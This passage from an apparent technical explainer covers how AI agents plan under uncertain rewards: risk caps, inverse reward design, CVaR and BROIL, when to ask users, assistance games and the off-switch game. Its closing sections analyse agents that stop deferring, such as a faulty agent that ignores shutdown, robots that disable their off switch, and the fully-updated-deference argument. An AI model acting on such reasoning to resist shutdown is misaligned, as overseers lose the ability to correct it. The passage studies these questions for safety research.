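In all of these systems, the planner also estimates whether its plans are safe, so it can select a plan because it has underestimated the risk. Suppose 50 attractive plans each have a true risk of 8%, and the planner's independent estimates have a standard error of two percentage points. Each plan has about a 7% chance of appearing to meet a 5% cap, so there is a 97% chance that at least one will, and the planner will choose from those that do. A second check with fresh errors of the same size would pass the chosen plan only 7% of the time, while one that repeated the planner's errors would always pass it.

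Safeguarded AI, a programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), set out to build the separate check. In *Safeguarded AI*, Dalrymple (2024) proposed a "gatekeeper" that lets an AI system act only within agreed limits. Human experts and AI systems would first write a mathematical model of the relevant part of the world and a safety specification. The specification might set an upper bound on the probability of harm to anyone who would have been unharmed if the AI had done nothing. An AI system would then search for a proof that a given controller meets the bound. If the proof failed, control would pass to a backup policy that performs less well but has stronger guarantees.

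The proposal relies on proofs being much easier to check than to find. The AI system that searches for a proof can be a black box because it must deliver a *certificate* that a small, independently verified program can check. One type on Dalrymple's list is a *supermartingale*. In its simplest form, it assigns every state a number that is never negative, is at least 1 in every unsafe state, and on average doesn't rise from one step to the next. The chance of ever reaching an unsafe state is then at most the number assigned to the starting state. A starting value of 0.03 therefore proves that the risk is at most 3%, however many steps the task takes. Finding suitable numbers for a power grid may take enormous effort, but the checker only has to confirm these conditions, none of which involves more than a single step.

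In November 2025, ARIA announced in *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* that it had stopped selecting a team for the machine-learning part of the programme, which was to develop the AI capabilities that the gatekeeper needed. Dalrymple explained that frontier models had improved faster than he expected and would probably acquire many of those capabilities anyway. He has since become the programme's technical advisor, and Nora Ammann now directs it, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page.

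The revised plan dates from May 2026. Ammann reports in *Safeguarded AI* that £18 million originally meant for training models has gone to open-source tools for mathematical modelling and verification. She also thinks timely international agreement on a gatekeeper workflow is less likely than before. The programme, due to end in late 2027, now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. Its design still includes probabilistic bounds on harm and checkable certificates, but it no longer depends on powerful AI running only behind a gatekeeper.

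Cybersecurity suits this approach because engineers can often state exactly what a secure program must do, but a user's wishes are harder to write down. Ammann notes that as AI systems take over the proofs, trust comes to depend on the specifications and the assumptions behind them, and the programme funds work to help people state and inspect both. On the laptop, a verifier could prove that the assistant never carries out a plan whose computed risk exceeds 5%. But it would have to accept the 10% for the videos, which comes from one old deletion and a guess about why people delete things.

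## Protecting the plan against a wrongly written reward

A safety cap covers only the harms that someone has written into the constraint. Within the cap, the agent still follows the reward, which can also be wrong. Suppose a developer gives a disk-cleaning assistant one point per gigabyte freed, and it behaves well in tests on machines that hold only caches and installers. On a laptop with family videos, the assistant also earns points for deleting the videos, because the developer didn't consider them when writing the reward.

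*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposed that an agent should treat the written reward as evidence of what the designer wanted, not as the definition of its goal. The agent should interpret that evidence in light of the settings the designer wrote the reward for.

### The written reward as evidence

*Inverse reward design* means inferring the true reward from the one a designer wrote. It assumes that designers tend to write rewards that produce good behaviour, as judged by the true reward, in the environment they have in mind.

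The reward of a path is a weighted sum of its features, such as the number of steps on grass. Let $w^*$ be the true weights and $\tilde w$ the written ones. Let $\tilde\varphi$ be the average feature totals of the behaviour that $\tilde w$ produces in the training environment. The likelihood is

$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*) = \frac{e^{\beta\, w^* \cdot\, \tilde\varphi}}{\sum_{\tilde w'} e^{\beta\, w^* \cdot\, \tilde\varphi'}}$$

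The sum runs over every reward the designer could have written, and $\tilde\varphi'$ is the behaviour each one would have produced. This is the exponential choice model again, where the action is writing a reward and $\beta$ measures how good the designer is at writing one.

Suppose a robot can cross a yard by a 10-step dirt path or a 6-step shortcut over grass, and it loses one point for every dirt step. Under the written reward, it takes the path. If the robot truly loses three points for every grass step, it loses 10 points on the path and 18 on the shortcut. With $\beta = 0.5$ and equally many possible written rewards leading to each route, the probability that the designer writes a reward leading to the path is then 0.98. If the robot truly loses only one point for every grass step, it loses 6 points on the shortcut, and that probability falls to 0.12. Observing the written reward therefore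 multiplies the odds that a grass step loses three points rather than one by about eight.

Adding a weight for lava leaves the probability at 0.98, whether a step on lava truly loses 1,000 points, has no effect or earns 1,000. The yard contains no lava, so the lava total is zero for every reward the designer could have written. The lava weight is therefore multiplied by zero in the numerator and in every term of the denominator, and it drops out. If the prior treats the weights as independent, the posterior for the lava weight is the same as its prior, even if the designer set that weight to zero.

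Features that always occur together cause a similar problem. If winning a race and collecting points coincide in every training run, a reward for points produces the same behaviour as a reward for winning. The likelihood is the same whichever one the designer cared about, so the agent should stay unsure which it was.

*Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), a follow-up, explains that the agent can make this inference only if it knows which rewards the designer was choosing among and how a reward turns into behaviour. The denominator also takes a lot of computation, because each possible written reward requires solving its own planning problem. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two approximations. One uses a random sample of possible rewards. In the other, the agent works out how it would behave in the training environment under the written reward, treats this behaviour as if a person had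 demonstrated it $\beta$ times, and runs ordinary inverse reinforcement learning. A higher $\beta$ means the agent trusts the designer more.

Writing rewards for several environments gives more evidence about the true reward than writing one for a single environment. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), the designer writes a separate reward for each environment, and the system combines them as separate observations of one true reward. A reward written for a yard with lava would supply the missing evidence about lava. The paper reports that this approach made the designer's job easier and improved the resulting behaviour.

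### The Lavaland experiment

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested their method in Lavaland, a simulated grid where a robot should reach a target quickly, stay off the grass and avoid lava. The designer writes a reward for a training map that is 70% dirt and 30% grass, but about 5% of the test map is lava. The team compared how often the robot entered lava cells when it used their method and when it took the written reward literally.

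In the simplest of the four versions, the robot has a feature for each terrain, including lava, and the weights in the written reward are random. In the next, two sensors report the terrain and always agree during training, but on the test map one sensor reads lava as the target and the other reads it as grass. A robot that takes the written reward literally may head straight for the lava if that reward relies on the sensor that reads lava as the target.

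The other two versions are more realistic, because the designer forgets that lava exists and the robot has no feature for it. The robot receives only 50 numbers about each cell, drawn from a distribution that depends on the terrain. The designer either fits a linear reward to 1,000 samples of the known terrains, or builds a classifier that labels each cell as dirt, grass or target and assigns a reward to each label.

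In the first three versions, inverse reward design kept the robot out of the lava far more reliably than literal planning. Both methods did much worse with the classifier. A classifier with three labels has to assign one of them to each lava cell, and when the map has several lava cells, it will probably label at least one of those cells as a target.

These were small simulations with simulated designers. A robot that never moved would have scored perfectly on the team's measure, so the experiment doesn't show how much the caution reduced the robot's performance. The team had also chosen its planning method by comparing several variants on the features of the two simple versions, which probably makes the results for those versions look better than they should. If the features were the red, green and blue values of each cell, probably no weighted sum of them would express "avoid lava", so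 the true reward wouldn't be among the robot's hypotheses.

### Why worst-case planning needs a reference point

The posterior alone doesn't keep the robot out of the lava. Ramachandran and Amir's result implies that a planner that maximises the average value behaves as if the mean reward were certain, so if the prior for lava is centred on zero, the robot walks across it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore had the robot sample rewards from the posterior and pick the path with the best worst-case score across those samples.

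The researchers compared two ways to define the worst case. The robot can find the single sampled reward that makes the whole path worst, or it can choose the worst sampled reward separately at each step. Choosing separately is more pessimistic, but it was substantially more robust in their tests. They suspect this is because the robot had only a limited number of samples. A single sample protects a whole path only if it is pessimistic about every dangerous terrain at once, whereas choosing at each step only requires that some sample be pessimistic about each terrain.

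Another difficulty with worst-case planning is that its choice can depend on where each reward sets zero. A person's behaviour shows how they rank options, but not where they put zero. Suppose rewards A and B are equally likely. A northern route is worth 6 under A and 1 under B, and a southern route is worth 2 under A and 3 under B. The worst cases are 1 for north and 2 for south, so the robot goes south. Adding 10 points to both routes under B changes nobody's preferences, but the worst cases become 6 for north and 2 for south, so the robot goes north. Averaging favours north both times.

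The robot therefore has to score each path against a baseline. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried using its starting position, its typical behaviour in training, and the other available paths as baselines. Training behaviour worked best. With this baseline, a robot in doubt tries to do what it would have done on the training map. They thought this worked because the test maps closely resembled the training maps, and they expected the best baseline to depend on the situation.

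### The percentile criterion

Worst-case planning gives a reward function with probability 0.001 the same power over the plan as one with probability 0.5. Delage and Mannor (2010), in *Percentile Optimization for Markov Decision Processes with Parameter Uncertainty*, studied a milder objective that lets the planner disregard a stated fraction $\varepsilon$ of the probability:

$$\max_{\pi,\,y}\; y \quad \text{subject to} \quad P\big(V_R(\pi) \ge y\big) \ge 1-\varepsilon$$

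The planner looks for the highest number $y$ such that some policy is worth at least $y$ with probability $1-\varepsilon$. This resembles a chance constraint, except that the planner maximises the threshold instead of taking it as given. Setting $\varepsilon$ to zero gives worst-case planning, and setting it to 0.5 maximises the median. Behzadian, Russel and colleagues (2019), in *Optimizing Percentile Criterion Using Robust MDPs*, point out that $y$ is useful in itself, because if it is too low, the people in charge can collect more data before deploying a policy.

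The problem is tractable when the rewards follow a normal distribution and the agent knows how its actions affect the world. Let $u$ list how often a policy takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. The policy's value is the sum of these frequencies times the rewards, so it is normal too, and the planner maximises

$$\mu \cdot u - z\sqrt{u^\top \Sigma u}$$

where $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of the rewards. This is the score minus a safety margin that decided whether the hotel was acceptable, now used as the objective. Standard solvers handle it efficiently as a *second-order cone program*.

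The formula makes the agent spread its risk. Suppose a task takes 100 steps, all counted equally, and each step earns one point on average with a standard deviation of one. If every step crosses the same unfamiliar terrain, the errors add up and the total has a standard deviation of 100. At the 5th percentile, the plan scores 100 − 164.5 = −64.5. If the steps cross 100 terrains with independent rewards, the standard deviation of the total is only 10, and the plan scores about 83.5.

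For other distributions, the problem is usually hard. Chen and Bowling recount in *Tractable Objectives for Robust Policy Optimization* that Delage and Mannor showed it is NP-hard in general, even over a short fixed horizon, so no known algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time. The difficulty is choosing which possible rewards to disregard. With 100 equally likely rewards and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, there are about 17 trillion ways to pick the ten for which the plan may fail.

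*Distributionally robust chance-constrained Markov decision processes* (2022) notes that the efficient method also works for other distributions with the same elliptical symmetry as the normal distribution. But *Risk-Averse MDPs under Reward Ambiguity* (2023) objects that the planner still has to know the precise distribution. One response is to require the guarantee to hold for every distribution in a stated set.

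Behzadian and colleagues, who study uncertainty about how the world responds to actions, avoid the hard problem in a different way. They build a set of possible worlds that contains the true one with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$, then plan for the worst world in the set. The resulting value is a valid guarantee, though not always the best one. They show that a smaller set doesn't necessarily give a better guarantee, because it matters more that the set is narrow in the direction that affects the plan's value.

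### Two plans under three criteria

CVaR, the average over a stated worst fraction of cases, can also serve as an objective. An example with three possible rewards, with probabilities 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10, shows how it differs from the mean and the percentile.

| Plan | Reward A (0.45) | Reward B (0.45) | Reward C (0.10) | Mean | 10% percentile | CVaR, worst 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 10 | −20 | 7 | 10 | −20 |
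| Y | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4.9 | 5 | 4 |

The mean and the percentile prefer X, and CVaR prefers Y.

The mean does not show how X's value varies across the rewards. X would have the same mean if it were worth 7 under every reward. The mean does depend on the size of the loss, so a value of −60 under reward C would lower X's mean to 3 and make Y the better plan.

The percentile does not depend on how bad a plan is under the rewards the planner disregards. X would still score 10 if it were worth minus a million under reward C. The percentile is also very sensitive to small errors in the probabilities. If reward C had probability 0.11, the planner could no longer disregard it, and X's score would fall from 10 to −20.

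CVaR depends only on the worst tenth of cases, so it would still rank Y above X even if X were worth 1,000 under both likely rewards. CVaR changes more gradually with the probabilities, though. If reward C had a probability of 5%, X's CVaR would be −5, because half of the worst tenth would be good cases. X ranks above Y only when the probability of reward C falls below about 1.7%.

Chen and Bowling describe all of these objectives as ways of weighting the percentiles of a plan's value. The mean weights them all equally, the percentile criterion puts all the weight on one, and CVaR spreads the weight evenly over the lowest. They also give a method that works for any distribution the planner can sample from. It draws, say, 1,000 possible worlds, finds the 100 where the current policy does worst, and improves the policy on a world drawn at random from those. With many samples, this comes close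 to optimising CVaR over the worst 10%.

### Mixing the average with the worst cases

Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, combine the mean with CVaR, so that neither the likely rewards nor the bad ones drop out. Their method, BROIL, looks for the policy that maximises

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_R\big[V_R(\pi)\big] + (1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{CVaR}\big[V_R(\pi)\big]$$

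At $\lambda = 1$ the agent considers only the average, and at $\lambda = 0$ only the worst cases. In the example, the agent chooses X when $\lambda$ is above 0.92.

The CVaR term applies only to uncertainty about what the person wants. For each reward function $R$, $V_R(\pi)$ already averages over random outcomes, and CVaR then averages $V_R(\pi)$ over the reward functions under which the policy does worst. The posterior over reward functions can come from demonstrations or from inverse reward design.

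The planner draws a sample of reward functions and describes a policy by how often it takes each action in each state. Because the policy's value under each sampled reward is linear in those frequencies, the problem becomes a linear program, which computers can solve quickly. Brown and colleagues report solving problems with thousands of states in a few hundred seconds on a laptop.

In one of their experiments, a factory has machines that age through four states, and in each state the agent can replace parts or do nothing. Replacing parts has a fairly predictable cost. Doing nothing is cheap on average but could be very expensive, especially for old machines. With $\lambda = 1$, the agent never replaces anything. With $\lambda = 0$, it sometimes replaces parts in the second and third states and always does so in the fourth. At intermediate values of $\lambda$, Brown and colleagues found that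 giving up a little average return greatly improved the worst cases. They used 2,000 sampled rewards and CVaR over the worst 1%, so each policy's worst-case score was an average over only 20 samples.

In another experiment, the agent sees one demonstration on a grid of white and red cells. The demonstrator prefers white but never visits the top right corner, where the shortest way out leads through red. An agent that plans for the mean reward takes this shortcut. At $\lambda = 0$, the cautious agent's route depends on the reference point, as it did in Lavaland. If it judges routes by its own total reward, it still crosses one red cell, because white cells could carry a penalty too and a long detour crosses many of them. If it judges them by its reward relative to the demonstrator's, it avoids red entirely, because the demonstrator never stepped on red and any penalty for red would lower only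 the agent's reward.

Relative to the demonstrator, BROIL performed better than two earlier methods in both the average and the worst cases. One of these methods ignored risk, and the other planned for the worst possible reward. Brown and colleagues scored all the methods on rewards drawn from the posterior that BROIL had used for planning, so the comparison does not show whether that posterior is right. The obstacle tests of Chou and colleagues have the same limitation.

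### BROIL for robots and games

The linear program requires a list of all states and exact knowledge of what each action does. Javed, Brown and colleagues (2021), in *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, removed both requirements. Their version, PG-BROIL, improves a policy by trial and error. It runs the current policy, scores every run under every reward hypothesis, and identifies the hypotheses under which the policy does worst. Then it adjusts the policy, giving each hypothesis a weight of

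$$P(R_i)\left(\lambda + \frac{1-\lambda}{q}\,\mathbf{1}[R_i \text{ is among the worst}]\right)$$

where $q$ is the fraction of cases that CVaR covers, and the bracket counts as 1 if the condition is true and 0 otherwise. With $\lambda = 0.5$ and $q = 0.1$, a hypothesis among the worst gets 11 times the weight of an equally probable one outside that group. Scoring the same runs under many rewards takes more computation but no extra practice in the environment.

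Javed and colleagues first gave the agent a distribution over rewards directly. In one task, a robot moves towards a goal and can cut through a grey region. Each step there has a 5% chance of losing 500 points and a 5% chance of losing 40, but it more often earns a bonus, and the average is a gain of 5 points. With a high $\lambda$, the robot drives straight through. At $\lambda = 0.45$ it partly avoids the region, and at low values it takes a longer path around almost all of it. At $\lambda = 0$ training became unstable, and the resulting policy did worse than the $\lambda = 0.2$ policy in both the average and the worst cases.

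Agents then learned from a few comparisons between demonstrations. In TrashBot, a robot should pick up litter in a white area and stay out of its grey border. One of the researchers steered the robot in the demonstrations, and the agent learned from three comparisons between them. The table gives averages over ten training runs with 100 test episodes each.

| What the robot optimises | Pieces of litter | Steps in the grey border |
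|---|---|---|
| PG-BROIL, a mix of mean and CVaR | 8.4 | 0.1 |
| The mean reward of the same posterior | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| The single best-fitting reward | 2.6 | 1.2 |
| Copying the demonstrator's actions | 3.4 | 2.7 |
| Imitation that guards against bad luck | 1.1 | 2.2 |

The comparison with the mean reward is the most informative, because both robots had the same beliefs. The better demonstrations had mostly stayed in the white area, so the mean reward was about as high for being there as for picking up litter. A robot could score well under it by driving around and collecting little. But many individual hypotheses gave the white area a negative weight. A robot that also had to score tolerably under those hypotheses couldn't rely on the white area for points, so it picked up litter.

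The last row of the table comes from RAIL, which learns a single reward and is cautious about chance events under that reward. Its poor score shows that this caution does not protect the plan when the reward itself may be wrong.

In a second task, a robot arm reaches for a target, and a region that the demonstrations never entered sometimes lies in the way. Over 200 steps, the arm that optimised the mean reward spent 13.5 steps in the unfamiliar region and 94.5 at the target. PG-BROIL spent 1.7 steps in the region and 102.0 at the target. The difference of 7.5 steps at the target is weak evidence of an improvement, because the counts varied widely between episodes and came from only three training runs. In the video game Boxing, also with three training runs, PG-BROIL landed an average of 23.9 more hits than it took. None of the five other methods did better than 1.7, and most were roughly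 even with their opponent.

The TrashBot and Boxing results use the $\lambda$ that worked best for each (0.8 and 0.3), which developers couldn't have identified without knowing the true reward. The arm experiment used 0.15. Javed and colleagues also designed TrashBot with a misleading feature that agents were likely to exploit, which is where hedging should help most.

### Robots that avoid what they are unsure about

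A person can also teach a robot by correcting it. *Including Uncertainty when Learning from Human Corrections* (Losey and O'Malley, 2018) gives the example of a robot arm carrying coffee past a laptop and a table. The user pushes the arm away from the laptop, and the push also happens to move it away from the table. Earlier methods kept only a best estimate of the user's preferences, so a robot using them would conclude that the user wants it to avoid both.

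Losey and O'Malley use a *Kalman filter*, a standard method for tracking an unknown quantity through noisy measurements. After each correction, the robot moves its estimate of the preference weights in proportion to the change the user made:

$$\hat\theta_{\text{new}} = \hat\theta + K\,\big(\varphi_{\text{corrected}} - \varphi_{\text{planned}}\big)$$

Earlier methods used a fixed learning rate in place of $K$. The filter computes $K$ from the current uncertainty, so weights the robot is unsure about can change more, and it updates that uncertainty after every correction. In simulations with deliberately biased users, the filter learned faster than the earlier method.

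When the user stops giving corrections, the robot plans cautiously. It considers its best estimate of the weights, plus estimates one standard deviation higher or lower for each source of uncertainty, and prefers a path that does well under the worst of them. In Losey and O'Malley's simulated examples, a robot that was confident about the laptop but unsure about the table kept further from the table. They show example paths but don't measure how much this caution helps or hurts.

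One standard deviation is a mild worst case, because a normally distributed weight has a 16% chance of falling more than one standard deviation below its mean. Losey and O'Malley also had to simplify the planning for a real arm. Their robot finds the best path for each estimate, picks the estimate whose best path scores lowest, and follows that path, instead of finding the path with the best worst case.

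This shortcut can fail when the robot is unsure about two things at once. Suppose the route over the laptop scores 0, or −10 if the user objects to it. The route over the table scores −1, or −11 if the user objects to it, and a detour scores −3. The detour has the best worst case, but the shortcut considers only one objection at a time. If the user objects to the laptop route, the best path is over the table, which scores −1. If the user objects to the table route, the best path is over the laptop, which scores 0. The robot picks the path with the lower score and carries the coffee over the table, although it doesn't know whether the user objects to that route.

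### What the caution costs

An agent that hedges against everything it hasn't seen may do very little. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that their robot avoids good surprises as well as bad ones, and would steer around a giant pot of gold. Brown and colleagues give the example of a car that never merges onto a busy motorway.

The experiments suggest that moderate hedging gives up much less than that. In the factory, hedging reduced the average return only slightly, and in TrashBot and the robot arm it did not hurt performance on the main tasks. Averaging wasn't a neutral baseline in TrashBot, because the mean reward was itself misleading. When the beliefs are sound and the risky option is better on average, hedging necessarily lowers the average return. In the earlier example, choosing Y over X gives up 30% of the average value.

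The 2026 tests of learned safety limits by Lin and Brown and by Li, Ruan and Geng showed a similar pattern. Moderate caution usually reduced reward only slightly, while extreme caution reduced it far more. However, those tests measured caution about the limits, not about the reward.

On the laptop, the assistant's choice depends on the penalty $\lambda$. Suppose the developer set it to 100 GB per wrongly deleted item, but tested the assistant only on machines full of disposable files. The penalty never affected the assistant's behaviour in those tests, so inverse reward design treats the right value as unknown. Say the assistant gives 100 GB a probability of 0.9 and 1,000 GB a probability of 0.1, whatever the keep-list is. The average penalty is then 190 GB. Without a cap, an assistant that maximises the average reward would delete all four items, because backup-old is worth deleting at any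 penalty below 200 GB.

The 5% cap prevents that. It leaves the caches and the old builds as candidates, and the objective determines the choice between them. The scores below are in gigabytes after penalties, and CVaR is taken over the worst 10% of combinations of keep-list and penalty.

| Plan | Mean | CVaR |
|---|---|---|
| Delete caches and old builds | 27.4 | −41 |
| Delete old builds | 14.3 | −37 |
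| Delete caches | 13.1 | −4 |
| Delete nothing | 0 | 0 |

When $\lambda$ is above 0.72, the assistant deletes the caches and old builds, which frees 35 GB. Between 0.23 and 0.72 it deletes only the caches, and below 0.23 it deletes nothing, even though the cap would allow it to free 35 GB.

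## When to ask the user or wait

A cautious agent can only choose among the plans it already has, and on the laptop the best plan within the 5% cap frees 35 GB. The user knows which folders matter, so one answer could make a better plan safe enough to carry out.

### What a question is worth

The *value of information* is how much better an agent expects to do if it chooses its plan after hearing the answer to a question instead of before. If no answer could change the plan, asking has no value, however unsure the agent is.

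The assistant can ask whether it may delete the videos or whether it may delete backup-old. It expects a yes for the videos with probability 0.9, which would add 30 GB to the plan, and a yes for backup-old with probability 0.7, which would add 60 GB.

| Question | Chance of reaching 40 GB | Expected space freed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 35 GB |
| Videos | 0.9 | 62 GB |
| Backup-old | 0.7 | 77 GB |

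Asking about the videos is better if the user needs 40 GB, while asking about backup-old is better if the user wants as much space as possible. An assistant that always asked about whatever it was least sure of would ask about backup-old in both cases.

The cap makes asking more valuable. Suppose there were no cap, but a penalty of 100 GB per wrongly deleted item. The assistant would then expect to gain 30 − 10 = 20 GB by deleting the videos unasked and 27 GB by asking first, so the question would be worth 7 GB. Under the cap, the assistant can't delete the videos unasked, so the same question is worth 27 GB.

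These figures assume that a yes is always right. Suppose people who want an item kept say yes by mistake 5% of the time. After a yes for the videos, there is still a 0.6% chance that they are protected, and the whole plan's risk is 4.5%. After a yes for backup-old, the chance is 2.1%, because the assistant was less sure about it to begin with, and the plan's risk is 6.0%. In that case, the assistant would have to keep the old builds and free 75 GB instead of 95.

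Questions also take up the user's time. Fang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Mitigation and Intent Inference*, built a planner for search-and-rescue drones that counts this cost. A fire or a net may block the drone's route, and the operator can say whether it does. The planner charges $\lambda_1$ for each interruption and $\lambda_2$ for each object the operator has to check, then finds the questions with the lowest expected total cost:

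$$V(s) = \min_U \Big[\lambda_1 + |U|\,\lambda_2 + \mathbb{E}\big[V(s')\big]\Big]$$

Here $s$ is the information the planner has so far, $U$ is the set of objects it asks about next, and $s'$ is the information it will have after the answers. The cost $V$ is zero once every remaining possibility leads to the same route, so the planner never asks about an object that couldn't affect the choice of route.

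In the laptop example, suppose each interruption carries a penalty of 5 points, plus 1 point for each folder asked about. To reach 40 GB, the assistant can ask about the videos first and ask about backup-old only if the user says no. The average penalty is then 6 + 0.1 × 6 = 6.6 points, compared with 7.8 in the opposite order and 7 for asking about both at once. If the interruption penalty is 20 points, asking about both at once has the lowest average penalty, at 22 points compared with 23.1 for asking about the videos first. Each approach has a 97% chance of reaching the target.

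Fang and colleagues report that their planner cut interaction cost by 51.9% compared with the baselines, while every task still succeeded. But it assumes every answer is correct, and it keeps asking until only one route remains, even if the alternatives are nearly as good. It also has to consider every combination of unknown objects, which is practical only when few objects are unknown.

An agent can also wait and watch. *Proactive Assistance Agent with Online Goal Recognition* (Shen, Hu and Zhang, 2026) describes an agent that infers a person's goal from their actions and decides when and how to help without asking. In grid-world tests, it made collaboration more efficient than existing algorithms did. Watching doesn't interrupt the person, but it only helps if they do something informative. For example, someone who hasn't opened backup-old for years probably won't open it while the agent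 is watching.

### Assistance games

In these examples, the agent treats the person as a source of answers. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) instead treats the person as a second player in what is now usually called an *assistance game*. A human and a robot act in the same world and receive the same reward, but only the human knows the reward function. The robot starts with a prior over it and sees everything the human does.

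The shared reward gives the human a reason to teach and the robot a reason to learn, without anyone programming either behaviour. It also means that a robot that watches someone make coffee every morning should learn to bring them coffee, not to want coffee itself.

People behave differently when they are teaching than when they are just doing a task. In one example, a person makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. A robot then makes 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ to the person and a staple $1-\theta$, and the robot starts with a uniform prior over $\theta$.

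Suppose a person slightly prefers paperclips to staples, with $\theta = 0.52$. Acting as if alone, they would make two paperclips, worth 1.04 points. A robot that takes this as ordinary behaviour infers that $\theta$ is between 0.5 and 1 and makes 90 paperclips, worth 46.8. If the person instead makes one paperclip and one staple, worth 1 point, the robot infers that they are nearly indifferent and makes 50 of each, worth 50. The person gives up 0.04 points from their own work and gains 3.2 from the robot's. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers should expect people to depart from expert behaviour to communicate, which is a problem for any inference method that assumes they don't.

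When two players hold different private information, finding the best pair of strategies is generally far beyond practical computation. In an assistance game, the only private information is the reward function, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues could reduce the game to a single-agent POMDP whose hidden state includes $\theta$. The robot then needs to remember only the current state and its posterior over $\theta$.

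A POMDP can still be intractable. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) solves the game exactly when the robot can resolve its uncertainty in a single step, such as by asking one well-chosen question. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) studies a version in which the two players interact repeatedly and learn as they go. Its efficient algorithms approach at least 63% of the reward of the best pair of strategies in hindsight. Under a widely believed assumption in complexity theory, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share.

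### The off-switch game

The reason for asking is also a reason to let someone stop the agent. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives a robot three options: act without waiting for the human, propose the action and wait for the human to approve it or switch the robot off, or switch itself off, which is worth 0.

Say the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. Acting at once is worth

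$$0.8 \times 10 - 0.2 \times 20 = 4$$

A human who knows which case is true approves the action only when it is good, so waiting is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8. The robot gains 4 points by leaving the switch alone, even though it has no built-in drive to survive or obey. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that with a perfectly rational human, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be good or bad.

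Now let the human judge wrongly at rate $e$, rejecting good actions and approving bad ones equally often. Waiting is worth

$$0.8 \times 10\,(1-e) - 0.2 \times 20\,e = 8 - 12e$$

This falls below 4 when $e$ exceeds one third, and the robot does better by acting at once. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues defend that result in some cases. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch.

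The threshold also depends on how confident the robot is. If it assigns the good case a probability of 0.99, acting is worth 9.7 and waiting is worth 9.9 − 10.1$e$. Waiting is then worse than acting if the human is wrong more than 2% of the time. An agent that is overconfident about the user's goal will therefore assign little value to asking, even if the user is a good judge.

Real mistakes probably depend on the stakes. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' model, people make more errors when less is at stake, following the same exponential formula as the earlier choice model. If the robot's belief about the action's value is normal, with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, its incentive to wait is

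$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\dot\pi] - |\mu|\,P(\text{override})$$

where $\dot\pi$ is how steeply the human's chance of approving rises with the action's value. The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty and with the human's ability to tell good actions from bad. The second is what the robot would expect to lose if the human overrode its best guess at random.

In simulations, the robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Making it more uncertain strengthened its incentive to wait but made it less useful, and the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from. The game leaves out the drawbacks of waiting. Someone who receives 50 requests a day may start approving all of them unread, and waiting is then worth 4, the same as acting, minus the time it takes.

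Later papers narrow the conditions under which an agent will defer to a human. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that a robot without uncertainty will disable its off switch when the human is only partly rational. *Human Control* (2023) gives conditions that together guarantee that an agent in an assistance game shuts down when it should. One is that the human never asks for an unnecessary shutdown, and another is that the agent knows everything the human has observed. Without that knowledge, the agent may misread an instruction. For example, if a user says that backup-old can be deleted, the assistant needs to know whether they have looked inside it recently.

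### Agents that stop deferring

The proofs assume that the robot's beliefs are right. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) examines the effect of one programming error. An agent can take a safe action worth 1 point or a gamble that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50, depending on a preference only the human knows. In 10% of agents, a sign error in the reward function turns the −50 into +54.

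For a faulty agent, the gamble is worth 2 or 54, in both cases more than the safe action and more than shutting down, which is worth 0. The agent is still unsure what the human prefers, but nothing it could learn would change its choice, so a shutdown instruction has no value to it. In 5% of cases, the agent is faulty and the human would lose 50 points, which is an average loss of 2.5 points over all cases. Whatever the human does, the points gained in the game can't make up for this loss.

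*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) argues for deference because a person's shutdown request is a credible signal of what they want. An agent that cares about human preferences is therefore unlikely to be indifferent between obeying the request and avoiding it. An agent that ignores emphatic requests must be either badly confused about those preferences or largely unconcerned with them. This argument is persuasive for agents that are roughly right about people, but a single sign error was enough to leave Carey's faulty agent badly confused.

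Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute objects to the approach on different grounds. In what he calls the problem of *fully updated deference*, an agent that has learned everything it can about human preferences has nothing more to gain from a human's decision. If it expects to reach that point, it already has a reason to avoid being switched off before then.

In the off-switch game, for example, an agent could disable the switch, study the human until it knows whether the action is good, then decide for itself. This would be worth 8 points minus the points lost to delay, compared with 8 − 12$e$ for waiting. If the delay loses fewer than 12$e$ points, studying the human is better than deferring to one who makes mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their game leaves out this option, since the human's decision is the agent's only source of information.

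Defenders of assistance games reply that this is harmless if the agent has learned the right preferences, because the human then gets what they want more reliably than by judging each action themselves. On this view, the danger comes from an agent whose hypotheses leave out the truth, so it becomes certain of something false, and the objection reduces to Carey's.

That reply is right about where the danger lies, but it doesn't restore people's ability to switch the AI off. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) gives the example of an AI that plans to cover the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour. It is unsure what the colour is and might well ask, but people would want to switch it off for a reason that isn't among its hypotheses. An agent would stop deferring whether it had learned everything correctly or had learned something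 false, so an observer couldn't rely on deference to tell which had happened.

How soon this matters depends on how much the agent can learn. The laptop assistant has one sentence of instruction and a few traces of past behaviour, so it still has a lot to learn.

### What a fixed limit adds

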